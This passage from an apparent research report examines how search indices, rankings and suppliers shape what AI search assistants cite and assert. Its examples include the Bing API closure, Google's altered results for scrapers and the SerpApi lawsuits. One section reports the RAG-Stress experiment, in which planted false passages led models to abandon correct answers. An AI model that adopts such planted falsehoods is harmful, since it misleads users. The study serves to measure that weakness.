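The pairing of the models also raises the shares in the middle column. Each provider contributed two models, and xAI's two were the same model with and without extended reasoning. If ten unrelated models were paired at random, the pairs would still explain about four-ninths (44%) of the differences between models on average, so the baseline for these shares is 44% rather than zero. The observed shares are well above that, so providers do differ.

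"Provider" also combines the index, the search product's design and the model family. Two models from one company may share an index, training data, training methods and rules for choosing citations. If they cite similar sources, any of these could be the reason.

Comparing models from the same provider gives some evidence about the separate effects of the model and the search index. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions, and GPT-5 mini took 31.2%. If both searched the same index, as Seo and colleagues assume, the model still affected which sources appeared. Perplexity's reasoning model had far fewer fidelity failures than its standard model (18.0% compared with 34.1%), but about as many suitability failures (31.5% compared with 30.0%). This is consistent with the idea that retrieval limits the choice of sources and the model affects how faithfully they are used. The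 researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the two causes, which would require giving different models the same retrieved pages.

Models can cite different sources and still give the same answer. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, though Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs. CITETRACE is good evidence that providers cite different kinds of sources, but it doesn't show how often an index changes what a model asserts.

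### When a page contradicts what the model knows

*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models abandon correct answers when a document contradicts them. The researchers put questions to 15 systems without documents and recorded which ones each system answered correctly. They then changed one statement in a relevant passage so that the passage supported a specific wrong answer. For one question, the correct answer was the video game series *Tomb Raider*, and the altered passage supported *Uncharted*.

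Their main measure is the misleading rate:

misleading rate = questions on which the system adopts the false answer / questions it had answered correctly without documents

A system that knew 200 answers and gave up 30 of them for the false ones would have a rate of 15%. The researchers measured it under two instructions. One allowed the system to rely on its own knowledge when a document conflicted with it, and the other told it to put the documents first even if they seemed mistaken. These are the averages for a set of trivia questions:

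| Type of system | Misleading rate, own knowledge allowed | Misleading rate, documents first |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models available through APIs | 9.8% | 21.9% |
| Four open models with 7–9 billion parameters | 24.5% | 37.0% |
| Four agents trained to search | 37.6% | 48.0% |

The API models usually kept their correct answers, but they gave them up more than twice as often when instructed to put documents first. An assistant's developer can therefore strengthen or weaken a supplier's influence without changing the search results.

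The search agents followed the altered passages most often. Their training may have taught them to rely on retrieved text, but they differ from the other systems in other ways, and each system's rate comes from a different set of questions. The experiment also used prepared evidence instead of live search, where a false page may appear alongside accurate ones.

### When the model's knowledge is out of date

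Models can also give an old answer when the search results contain the new one. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed since the models' training, such as a company's chief executive or a footballer's club. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, got 23.3% of the direct questions right.

The researchers then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same ten results for each fact. Most came from Brave, and the researchers added the page with the current answer if Brave had not ranked it in the top ten. Luna's accuracy rose to 91.8%, and the seven configurations scored between 85.8% and 95.4%, not counting cases in which they declined to answer. For facts like these, whether a model answers correctly depends mostly on whether the right page is in its results.

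Given the same search results, the models differed widely in how often they answered without opening a page. Qwen3-8B did so in 76.0% of cases, compared with 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b. Luna's rate also depended on the search tool, rising from 9.9% with the prepared results to 53.6% with OpenAI's own search.

In one test with OpenAI's search, Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, the payments company. It received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had become chief executive five months earlier.

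Across the seven configurations, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. Reading the page may not explain this difference, because models may open pages more often on easier questions. A test on sports claims gives stronger evidence that reading the page prevents errors. Google's Gemma-4-31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims when it had to find the right page among the results, but none when the researchers put that page directly in its prompt.

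Qwen3-8B endorsed 16 of 49 outdated claims when it had to find the page, and still endorsed 8 when the page was in its prompt. To see why, the researchers examined how strongly the model favoured each answer at successive stages of its internal processing, using prompts that named a footballer's old club and included a page naming the new one. Even when Qwen3-8B failed, the page had influenced it, as the new club was ahead at first and the old one overtook it only in the final stages.

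### Known, changed and unfamiliar facts

Search helps least, and can reduce accuracy, when a model can already answer correctly without it and the results are poor. Pham and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with Google results in its prompt. Its accuracy fell from 35.6% without search to 14.8% with it on questions whose answers had last changed before 2024, but rose from zero to 5.4% on questions whose answers had changed in 2025.

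Stronger models cope better with the same questions. GPT-5, using ChatGPT's search, improved from 37.8% to 63.8% on the full set. That comparison changes both the model and the search system, so it doesn't show which made the difference. Because the researchers chose questions with misleading or unhelpful results, DeepSeek-R1's losses are probably larger than in everyday use.

When a fact has changed, as with PayPal's chief executive, the model may have learned an old answer that competes with the search results. It has no old answer for a new fact, such as last month's recall of the fictional Calder 40 heater, and may have none for an obscure one. Without an old answer, it will probably follow the results more readily, unless they conflict with something else it has learned. This is an inference, because none of these experiments isolates obscure facts.

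### Searching when there is nothing to find

Searching can make a model less likely to admit that a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) studies over-searching, in which a model searches even though the results cannot improve its answer. Its test has 1,188 questions drawn from existing question sets, and about half of them are unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions are about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, and some rest on a false premise. Others leave out essential information, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

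Nine models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, answered questions with and without a search tool that covered Wikipedia. Search raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but made them less likely to decline unanswerable ones. Most of that drop came from a small model, Hermes3-3B, which correctly declined 60.8% of the unanswerable questions without search and only 27.5% with it. The rate for the other eight models fell by about 2.5 percentage points on average, so over-searching hurt most models much less than the overall average suggests.

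OpenAI's o4-mini gained most from its first search, and its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving once the search limit reached about seven. As the limit rose to 19, the model declined to answer fewer unanswerable questions and its costs kept growing.

Xie and colleagues also found that models declined to answer more often when the results included pages indicating that a question had no answer. If an index left out such pages, a model that would otherwise have declined might assert a guess.

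### When retrieval governs an answer

Retrieval governs an answer if different results would have led the model to assert something else. When a supplier removes a page, the chance that a given answer changes is the product of three probabilities:

P(answer changes) = P(model searches) × P(model loses the evidence it needs, given that it searches) × P(answer changes, given that loss)

In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test, GPT-5 mini searched on about 90% of news questions and 1% of common-knowledge questions. Suppose, using invented figures, that removing one page deprives the model of the evidence it needs in 20% of news searches, and that its answer changes in 80% of those cases. The removal would then change about 14% of its answers to news questions (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8).

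Common knowledge appears on many other pages, and the model can state it without searching. If the two later probabilities were 2% and 10% for such facts, the removal would change 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002% of answers, or one in 50,000.

The second probability is highest when few pages contain the fact, as with the Calder 40 recall notice. It also depends on reading depth, because a model that would not have opened the notice loses only what was in the snippet.

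The third depends on the model's own knowledge, the remaining pages and the developer's instructions. A model that sees only favourable reviews of the heater might still give a general warning about overnight use, but an instruction to prioritise the documents would make the warning less likely.

For facts that had changed since training, giving Luna search results that included the right page raised its accuracy by almost 70 percentage points compared with not searching. Changing the search supplier will usually have a smaller effect, because a second supplier often has the same page or another with the same fact. On the 100 hard SealQA questions, switching between Brave and Tavily changed whether 22 answers were correct, though some of those changes may have been due to chance. Nobody has yet run the same comparison, with repeated trials, on the ordinary questions people ask assistants.

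## Which sources rankings favour

Every ranking favours some sources over others. It may put large sites above small ones, or new pages above old ones. When a few indices serve many assistants, the same sources gain or lose prominence in all of them. Favouring some sources isn't always a fault, because a ranking can favour those that are accurate.

### How a ranking becomes uneven

Some sources are missing before ranking begins because their publishers block crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined the top million websites in August and September 2025. Of these, 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler, 6.0% blocked Perplexity's, and 10.6% blocked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI. Some news sites blocked every popular AI crawler except the one run by a company that had licensed their content. A new index can therefore lack news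 that Google has, however good its ranking is.

Publishers can also stay in an index but keep their pages out of one assistant. Google's opt-out, Google-Extended, withholds a site's pages from Gemini's training and from the searches behind its answers. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers that the other two often returned, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, and all 21 had opted out. The opt-out doesn't apply to AI Overviews, yet they also cited sites that had opted out less often than Google Search did. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for the sites' popularity and subject. Its cause is unknown.

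Search engines commonly treat links from other websites as a sign of authority, so well-known sites rank higher because they have more links. The higher ranking attracts more readers and may bring still more links.

An index's main language and its owner's other businesses also affect which sources get cited. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Liu, Hong and colleagues put the same 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, to ten assistants in March 2026. Of the sites that Baidu's Ernie cited, 94% had Chinese titles, while 76% of those ChatGPT cited had English ones. Ernie gave 24.4% of its citations to sites that Baidu owns, and Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, gave 25.9% to ByteDance's. Baidu's share of Ernie's citations was 13.7 times its share of the other assistants' citations. That figure probably overstates the favouritism, because the comparison includes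 English-language assistants that seldom cite Chinese sites. The pattern is milder at Google, where Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited YouTube and other Google pages more often than Google Search did.

Assistants may also favour newer pages. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the ages of pages cited for "best product" questions. For consumer electronics, the median page was 62 days old with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 130 days old with Google. For cars, the medians were 148 and 493 days, but the researchers could date only 44% of Google's pages about cars, so the true gap may differ. Favouring new pages would help a user find last month's recall of a heater, but it could make it harder to find an old safety standard that is still in force.

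The model can add to these preferences or offset them when it writes queries and chooses what to cite. For 300 questions about electronics, Chen and colleagues found that forums and social media made up 34% of Google's results, 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude's. Citations alone can't show whether the search supplier left these pages out or the model received them and didn't cite them.

### Two measures

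Jaccard overlap measures how similar two lists are. It divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items in both lists together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two assistants each cite ten pages and share three, they cite 17 distinct pages between them, so their overlap is 3/17, or 0.18. Identical lists have an overlap of 1. Lists of different lengths always score lower. For example, if one assistant cites four pages and another cites the same four plus 14 more, their overlap is only 4/18, or 0.22.

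The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly citations are spread across sites. With *n* sites, where site *i* receives *x*ᵢ citations and the average is *x̄*, it is:

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

Suppose four sites receive 1, 1, 1 and 7 citations. The absolute differences between all ordered pairs add up to 36, and dividing by 2 × 4² × 2.5 = 80, where 2.5 is the mean number of citations, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.45. Equal shares would give zero, and with many sites the coefficient approaches 1 when one site receives nearly all the citations.

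A low Gini coefficient doesn't mean that each user sees a variety of sources. An assistant that cites one site per answer, but a different one for each of ten questions, scores zero, as does one that cites the same ten sites in every answer.

*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reported a coefficient of 0.500 for Google's AI overviews in Chinese, and the site they cited most received 6.6% of all citations. The figures apparently for Baidu were 0.895 and 27.1%. Liu and colleagues found that Ernie gave 70.8% of its citations to 20 sites, compared with 20.5% for DeepSeek. Many of Ernie's 20 sites let ordinary users post.

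The answers in the Baidu and Google audit were fairly similar (median cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.81), even though the systems cited few of the same sites. But cosine similarity mainly reflects subject and wording, so two answers could score highly while giving opposite advice, such as "The Calder 40 is safe overnight" and "The Calder 40 is unsafe overnight".

### News from nine Latin American countries

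*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2026) tested whether people get less local news when they move from search engines to AI. The researchers collected 1,901 events from news coverage between April 29 and May 29, 2025, and turned each into a question. They sent 49,207 requests to Google, Bing, Yahoo and four models with web search: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity Sonar. The results describe an older generation of models.

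The requests simulated users in the United States or in the country concerned, asking in English or the national language. When simulated users were in the country concerned and asked in its language, an average of 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were local. The models' shares were 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower.

The study also measured how often the same outlets reappeared. If you pick two of a system's answers at random, then one outlet from each, and the outlets match once in every 24 attempts on average, the system's effective number of outlets is 24. A system that keeps returning to the same few outlets has a low number, even if it cites many outlets in total.

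| System | Effective outlets, local users | Effective outlets, US users asking in English | Local news for local users, compared with the average search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 24.3 | 79.9 | |
| Bing | 53.6 | 87.1 | |
| Yahoo | 44.9 | 82.6 | |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1 | 11.8 | −3.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.2 | 32.7 | −9.2 points |
| Grok 3 | 42.3 | 44.6 | −9.5 points |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18.4 | 34.7 | −11.6 points |

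For US users asking in English, every model drew on fewer outlets than every search engine. For local users, Claude and Grok drew on more outlets than Google but fewer than Bing or Yahoo. GPT-4o mini's figures are harder to compare because the researchers had only the sources it cited, not the full list it retrieved.

The choice of index can affect the share of local news as much as switching from a search engine to an AI model. Google returned the smallest share of the three search engines, and GPT-4o mini's share was not significantly lower than Google's. In Peru, Google's share differed from the other engines' by more than 20 points, more than any model's average shortfall against the average search engine. Kerche and colleagues didn't compare each model with its own search supplier, so the study doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from the index and how much from the model.

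Part of the pattern reflects how much local coverage exists on the web for a ranking to return. Countries with more registered web addresses generally had a higher share of local news, and Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where every system averaged more than 50%. Some events also had a natural foreign source. The researchers assigned a US judge's ruling on the deportation of Venezuelans to Venezuela, so a US newspaper that had covered the hearing counted as foreign news.

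For other users, the models sometimes returned more local news than search engines and sometimes less. For tourists, who asked in English from within the country, GPT-4o mini returned 5.9 points more than the average search engine, while Grok returned 7.6 points less.

### Do AI systems cite more obscure sites?

Other studies suggest that AI search draws on a wider range of sources. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search systems and to Google and Bing. Of all the sites that turned up, 37% appeared only in the AI results. All six AI systems had lower Gini coefficients than the two search engines, meaning they spread their citations more evenly.

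The evidence that AI systems spread citations more evenly than search engines is weaker than it looks. Only Gemini and Grok differed significantly from both search engines, and they cited the least. Gemini cited no sources in 38% of its answers, and Grok cited none in 82%. When a system makes fewer citations, more sites appear only once, which can lower the coefficient even if the system favours the same sites. The figures also pool tens of thousands of questions. For a single question, the AI systems cited 4.3 pages on average, while the search engines returned 10.3.

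Whether AI systems cite less popular sites depends partly on which search engine they are compared with. Zhang and colleagues used a ranking of the web's most popular sites, in which a higher number means a less popular site. The median site had these ranks:

| System | Median popularity rank |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 |
| Google | 746 |
| Perplexity | 1,362 |
| Google AI Mode | 1,809 |
| Bing | 2,412 |
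| Grok | 2,507 |
| Gemini | 3,805 |
| Copilot | 3,912 |

By this measure, five of the six AI systems cited less popular sites than Google, but only three cited less popular sites than Bing.

Different measures can give opposite results for the same system. In Kirsten and colleagues' tests, 81% of the sites cited by GPT-4o with optional search were among the million most visited, compared with 89% of Google's, so a larger share of GPT-4o's sites were very obscure. But among those in the top million, GPT-4o's sites had a median rank of 1,124 and Google's 2,352, so GPT-4o's were typically more popular.

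The same study found that 53% of the sites in AI Overviews were outside Google's top ten results for the question, and 27% were outside the top 100. With query fan-out, a page that ranks 150th for the original question may rank first for one of the related searches, so these sites weren't necessarily obscure or poorly ranked by Google.

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries and found that AI search surfaced significantly fewer long-tail (little-known) sites than traditional search, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues concluded. Both results could be right if one concerns the number of little-known sites and the other their share. Suppose a search engine returns ten sites, three of them little known, and an assistant cites four, two of them little known. The number falls from three to two, but the share rises from 30% to 50%. The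 queries also differed, since Zhang and colleagues took most of theirs from topics trending in the United States.

Google Search favoured popular sites more than AI Overviews did, especially in the top position. In Grossman and colleagues' data, the thousand most popular sites supplied 37.8% of all Google Search results, only 1.3 points more than in AI Overviews. Among sources ranked first, the gap was 12.7 points (52.7% compared with 40.0%). Gemini's sources were even less popular, partly because the publishers of many large sites it never cited had opted out.

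These differences in method explain much of the conflict. The studies don't support a general rule that AI search favours either obscure or well-known sites.

### Four assistants and few shared pages

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, found that AI assistants hardly ever cited the same pages, although they might be expected to share many citations if they depend on a few indices. Tannenbaum put 15 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google's AI search and Perplexity on June 6, 2026. The average Jaccard overlap between two assistants' cited pages was 0.0079, and 85% of the comparisons had no page in common. For whole sites, the overlap was 0.0265.

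All 15 questions were about software for measuring visibility in AI search, and Tannenbaum's company sells such software. Many similar marketing pages cover that subject, so assistants can easily choose different ones. The overlap would probably be higher for a question that only a few pages can answer, such as whether a regulator has recalled the Calder 40.

Low overlap is also possible when assistants use the same index. Suppose an index contains 200 suitable pages and two assistants each pick ten at random. On average they would share 10 × 10 / 200 = 0.5 pages, for an overlap of about 0.03. Tannenbaum calculated a higher chance overlap of 0.127 by drawing only from the pages that the four assistants had cited between them, but an index may contain many more suitable pages.

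Grossman and colleagues compared three Google systems that all draw on Google's index. The systems' source lists still overlapped little, and the overlap varied with the type of query. AI Overviews and Google Search had an overlap of 0.24 on debate questions but only 0.08 on shopping keywords. Random variation doesn't explain the low figures, because each system returned much more similar lists when the researchers ran the same query twice.

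Pooling makes the same two products look far more alike. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) combined all its questions and found that AI Overviews and ordinary Google results shared 68 of their 100 most common sites, which is a Jaccard overlap of 68/132, or 0.52. The studies used different questions, so their figures are only roughly comparable:

| Comparison | Items compared | Jaccard overlap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
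| AI Overviews and Google Search | Pages, for each question | 0.18 | Grossman and colleagues |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | Pages, for each question | 0.11 | Grossman and colleagues |
| AI Overviews, run twice | Pages, for each question | 0.66 | Grossman and colleagues |
| Gemini, run twice | Pages, for each question | 0.46 | Grossman and colleagues |
| AI Overviews and Google Search | Top 100 sites, all questions together | 0.52 | *Answer Bubbles* |
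| Two different assistants | Pages, for each question | 0.008 | Tannenbaum |
| The same assistant a day later | Pages, for each question | 0.33 | Tannenbaum |

Grossman and colleagues also used rank-biased overlap, which measures the similarity of two ranked lists from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of each list. AI Overviews and Gemini scored 0.15. Google and Bing, which have separate indices, scored 0.14 on a sample of 100 queries. Two systems that share an index can therefore cite pages that differ about as much as the results from two separate indices.

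Small changes to a query can produce different sources. Edits such as changing "what is" to "what's" reduced the rank-biased overlap between AI Overviews' source lists to 0.49, compared with 0.69 for two runs of the same query. When assistants write their own queries, the wording will usually vary more than this.

Tannenbaum's figures fit this explanation. Copilot and some of ChatGPT's answers rely on Bing's index, yet the overlap between the two assistants' citations was only 0.0029. Google and Perplexity had the highest overlap of any pair, at 0.0165. This is a weak test because ChatGPT also has other suppliers, but the figures show no sign that sharing an index leads to shared citations.

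The low overlap is therefore little evidence against a concentrated supply. It suggests that demoting one page will often affect only some of the assistants that use an index, because the others would have cited different pages anyway. But if the demoted page is the only one that contains a fact, the other assistants can't get that fact from the pages they cite instead.

### Established brands

A model can favour well-known names even when it answers without web search. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar 80 questions about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport in Italy. They collected 19,200 answers, half with web search and half without, and measured each brand's popularity by how often Italians searched for its name on Google.

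With web search on, the assistants named and cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. Turning on web search therefore barely changed the advantage of popular brands. But Gemini searched in only 44% of the cases where it could, so the comparison understates how much searching could change that advantage.

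One reason may be that the model chooses brands before it sees any results. For travel questions, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned were already in its first search query, compared with 7% of the least popular. An index is unlikely to return a small travel company if the query names its larger rivals. Adding a short description of the buyer slightly reduced the popular brands' advantage, perhaps because the model then had to match brands to a budget or a need.

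Popular brands may also sell better products, so Monaco and colleagues ran a second experiment that changed only the brand names. Four models ranked five product pages with web search turned off. One page appeared under its real brand in some trials and under an invented brand in others. Its average position was 3.21 with the real names and 3.65 with the invented ones. Even a less popular real brand did better than an invented one. But a more popular brand had no significant advantage over a less popular one, so the effect apparently depended on whether the model recognised the name, not on how famous it was.

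The search supplier may have more influence over how a model ranks brands it doesn't know well. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank products and businesses from search snippets, then shuffled the snippets. Shuffling moved well-known names, such as popular SUVs, by an average of 2.30 places and lesser-known ones, such as Toronto law firms, by 4.15. When the researchers told the model to use only the snippets, the lesser-known names moved by just 0.46 places. A developer's instructions can therefore reduce the effect of the order of the results.

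### When an uneven ranking is a fault

Monaco and colleagues propose that pages with equal content should receive equal rank. A ranking that fails this test may be unfair, but a brand name can carry information that the page doesn't. An established heater company has a record of recalls and repairs that a buyer can check, while an invented one has none. Some caution about an unknown name is reasonable for a product that could start a fire. But the same caution holds back a new company with a safer heater, which can't overcome it by describing its product accurately.

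Favouring the index owner's own pages is harder to defend, because ownership is not evidence of accuracy. But a high share of citations to those pages doesn't prove favouritism. Google's YouTube may have the best demonstration of how to bleed a radiator, and other companies' crawlers may not be able to reach some of Baidu's pages. A fair test would compare how the index ranks its owner's pages and other pages of similar quality on the same subject.

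The right share of local news sources depends on the question. If someone in Lima asks about a city council decision, leaving out Peruvian reporters who attended the meeting is probably a fault. Leaving out Peruvian reporters may not be a fault if the question is about a US court ruling. Kerche and colleagues recommend a mix of local and international sources but set no target for the share of each.

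More variety can also lower quality. When Grossman and colleagues asked what individual US politicians were known for, the AI systems cited government sites such as congress.gov less often than Google Search did. Sources rated medium or low for credibility made up 10.6% of Google Search's results, 11.4% of AI Overviews' and 15.0% of Gemini's, although only about half of the sources had ratings. Google Search's tendency to favour established institutions seems to have improved quality slightly here.

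The heater recall is a clearer case, because an index should put the safety regulator first for questions about recalls, even though always doing so would give it a high Gini coefficient. An index that put the manufacturer's page first because more websites link to it would favour popularity over the evidence the user needs.

Users' ratings are unlikely to show developers whether a ranking favours the right sources. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed more than 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models. About 9% were to news sources, and most of those went to a small number of outlets, which differed by provider. Neither the quality of the outlets nor their political leaning significantly affected which answers users preferred.

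## What a search supplier can change or withhold

A ranking can favour some sources without anyone planning it. A search supplier can also change its results or its terms on purpose, for legal, commercial or political reasons. The table illustrates seven of a supplier's powers using a fictional heater, the Calder 40, which a safety regulator has recalled.

| What the supplier does | How the answer could change | Who could notice |
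|---|---|---|
| Removes the recall notice | The model calls the heater safe or gives only general advice | Nobody, from these results alone |
| Moves the notice from third place to twelfth | The same, if the model reads ten results | A developer who requests more results |
| Cuts "stop using" from the snippet | The model mentions a recall but not the danger | A model that opens the page |
| Returns five results instead of ten | The model misses a notice in sixth place or lower | The developer, from the shorter list |
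| Raises the price | The developer allows fewer searches, and the model never looks for recalls | The developer |
| Changes the terms of use | The developer stops using these results for AI answers | The developer |
| Ends access | The assistant switches supplier or answers from training | The developer, and users if the assistant tells them |

Developers learn about new prices, new terms and the end of access from an invoice, a contract or an error message. They get no such notice when a page is missing or demoted, and the assistant still receives a full list of results and gives its user an answer with citations.

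### The closure of the Bing Search APIs

Microsoft announced on May 12, 2025 that it would close the Bing Search and Bing Custom Search APIs on August 11, giving developers about three months' notice. According to PPC Land (2025), it stopped accepting new customers immediately, and the closure covered both free and paid tiers. Microsoft wrote that existing instances would be "decommissioned completely", in a notice reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Search APIs To Retire August 11, 2025* (2025).

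heise online's *Now AI agents are coming* cites insiders who told Wired that large customers such as DuckDuckGo would keep long-term access to the Bing Search APIs, while small developers would lose theirs. On the day the APIs closed, Dubois's *Microsoft Retires Bing Search APIs Today* also reported an exception for the largest existing customers.

Microsoft directed everyone else to Grounding with Bing Search, a tool for agents built on its Azure cloud. The old API had returned search results that developers could use however they liked. With the new tool, an Azure agent decided whether to search, and Bing passed relevant extracts to the model. The developer received only the finished answer, with citations and a link to the Bing query. Because developers couldn't see the extracts, the tool couldn't replace the old API for anyone who wanted to rank the results differently or check what text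 the model had received.

The replacement also cost more, at $35 per 1,000 queries plus charges for the agent service, compared with $6, $15 or $25 for the old API's paid tiers, according to PPC Land. For an assistant that ran ten searches per answer, search charges would have risen from between 6 and 25 cents to 35 cents an answer. A developer can avoid the increase by allowing fewer searches, and users would have no way to tell.

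A Microsoft spokesperson told Wired that closing the Bing Search APIs was part of a strategy to meet demand for AI applications. Brian Brown, Brave's chief operating officer, suspected that Microsoft was acting against competitors, though Brave stood to gain customers by saying so. Bloomberg had already reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had threatened to cut off companies that used Bing's index to feed their own AI chat tools. Microsoft raised its API prices that May. A contributor to *Microsoft set to pull the plug on Bing Search APIs*, a thread on the forum of the rival British search engine Mojeek, also alleges that Microsoft made legal threats to paying customers that year.

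Developers who left Bing could buy results from Brave for $5 or $9 per 1,000 queries, or use scrapers. Microsoft didn't offer a replacement that developers could use with any model until it introduced Web IQ in June 2026. Selvam and Ghosh's comparison of Brave and Tavily suggests that developers who changed supplier in the meantime probably changed some of their assistants' answers.

### Google's limits on automated access

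Google, which refused to supply OpenAI in 2024, is also closing its Custom Search JSON API, a smaller official route to its index. Existing customers can make up to 10,000 queries a day at $5 per 1,000. The API is closed to new customers and will shut down on January 1, 2027, according to Google's *Custom Search JSON API*. Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* recommends Vertex AI Search to customers who need to search 50 or fewer sites, and asks those who need the whole web to contact Google. Google publishes no price for full access, according to heise online's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers*.

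Scrapers need no contract, but Google has made their work harder. *Why Google ranking data collection is changing* (Beus, 2026) lists the changes seen by SISTRIX, a company that measures websites' rankings. Until September 2025, one query could return 100 results. Google now returns at most ten, so a scraper needs ten queries to get the same list. Since June 2026, Google has also sent clicks through redirect addresses that hide each result's destination until someone follows the link. Because of this, companies that track rankings needed 500 to 1,000 requests per query by August, according to *Google forces rank trackers into 500 to 1,000 requests per query* (Rijo, 2026).

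In September 2026, automated visitors to Google began to receive the wrong results. Nozzle's *Poisoned Google SERPs* describes results pages that looked complete and normal but listed other websites in place of the usual ones. Nozzle, which tracks search rankings, recorded the sites that normally appeared for each search between August 20 and September 9, then flagged any later page where fewer than half of those sites appeared anywhere in the results.

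Between September 13 and October 21, Nozzle flagged the first or second page of results for 22.6% of searches, compared with 0.28% before. The share peaked at 43.5% on September 30, fell to between 4% and 6% in mid-October, and rose again to 35.7% on October 21. The first page of results for heating and cooling services in Queens, New York, lost eight of its ten sites. A search about local marketing services returned a steakhouse in Jackson Hole and a directory of county health departments.

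Other companies saw the same thing at different rates. Ahrefs' *An update on Google's poisoning of search results* (2026) puts the share at 5% to 20%, depending on who collected the data. Rijo's *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks* (2026) reports that DemandSphere found wrong results on about 11% of the pages it collected each day. Different definitions explain part of the spread. For example, Nozzle's own figure was 8.0% before it counted second pages.

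Google's motive is less certain than the altered results. Google had made no public statement by October 19, according to *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds* (Rijo, 2026). Nozzle infers intent from the timing, because large numbers of requests began failing on September 13 and a week later those that got through started returning wrong results. Beus believes Google mainly wants to keep its index from competitors such as ChatGPT and to stop developers from training open-weight models on its results. DemandSphere's founder, Ray Grieselhuber, gives a similar explanation. Both sell ranking data, so they have reason to prefer an explanation in which Google is not targeting them.

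All these measurements come from companies that track rankings, so they don't show how often assistants received the altered pages. An assistant that uses scraped Google results, as Peec AI believes ChatGPT does, could receive them. A model would probably ignore a steakhouse in a search about marketing. But Nozzle found that social sites and forums often filled the gaps, and a forum thread about heaters looks like an ordinary result. Nozzle could spot the change because it had weeks of earlier results for the same searches, which an assistant doesn't have for a rare question.

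### The lawsuits over scraping

Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that bans bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted work. Google accused SerpApi of evading SearchGuard, the system Google uses to block automated visitors to its results pages.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed all of Google's claims against SerpApi on July 20, 2026, but let Google try to revive some of them, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). She held that bypassing a block on results with no copyrighted content is not copyright circumvention, according to Search Engine Journal's *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*. Google could still pursue a narrower claim about copyrighted images in its Knowledge Panels, the information boxes that accompany some results. SerpApi (2026)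 responded that it would continue to serve AI companies.

In August, Google filed a new complaint against SerpApi that gave details of its licensing terms (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*) and dropped its arguments about Shopping and Maps results (Rijo, 2026, *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*). The judge dismissed this complaint too in November, because Google had not alleged enough facts, and gave it until November 30 to try again. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge did not rule that scraping is lawful.

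Another federal court has let most of Reddit's claims in a similar case proceed, though Reddit still has to prove them. Reddit alleges that Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to take extracts of Reddit posts from Google's results and feed them to its models. SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard can't control access to text that any human visitor can read. The court disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a lock that uses facial recognition to admit only a home's residents, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Reddit had also described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google, which Google's first complaint had failed to do.

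An AI company that relies on scraped results could therefore lose access to them through a court order. So far, Google's technical measures have disrupted scrapers more than its lawsuit has.

### Legal removals and censorship

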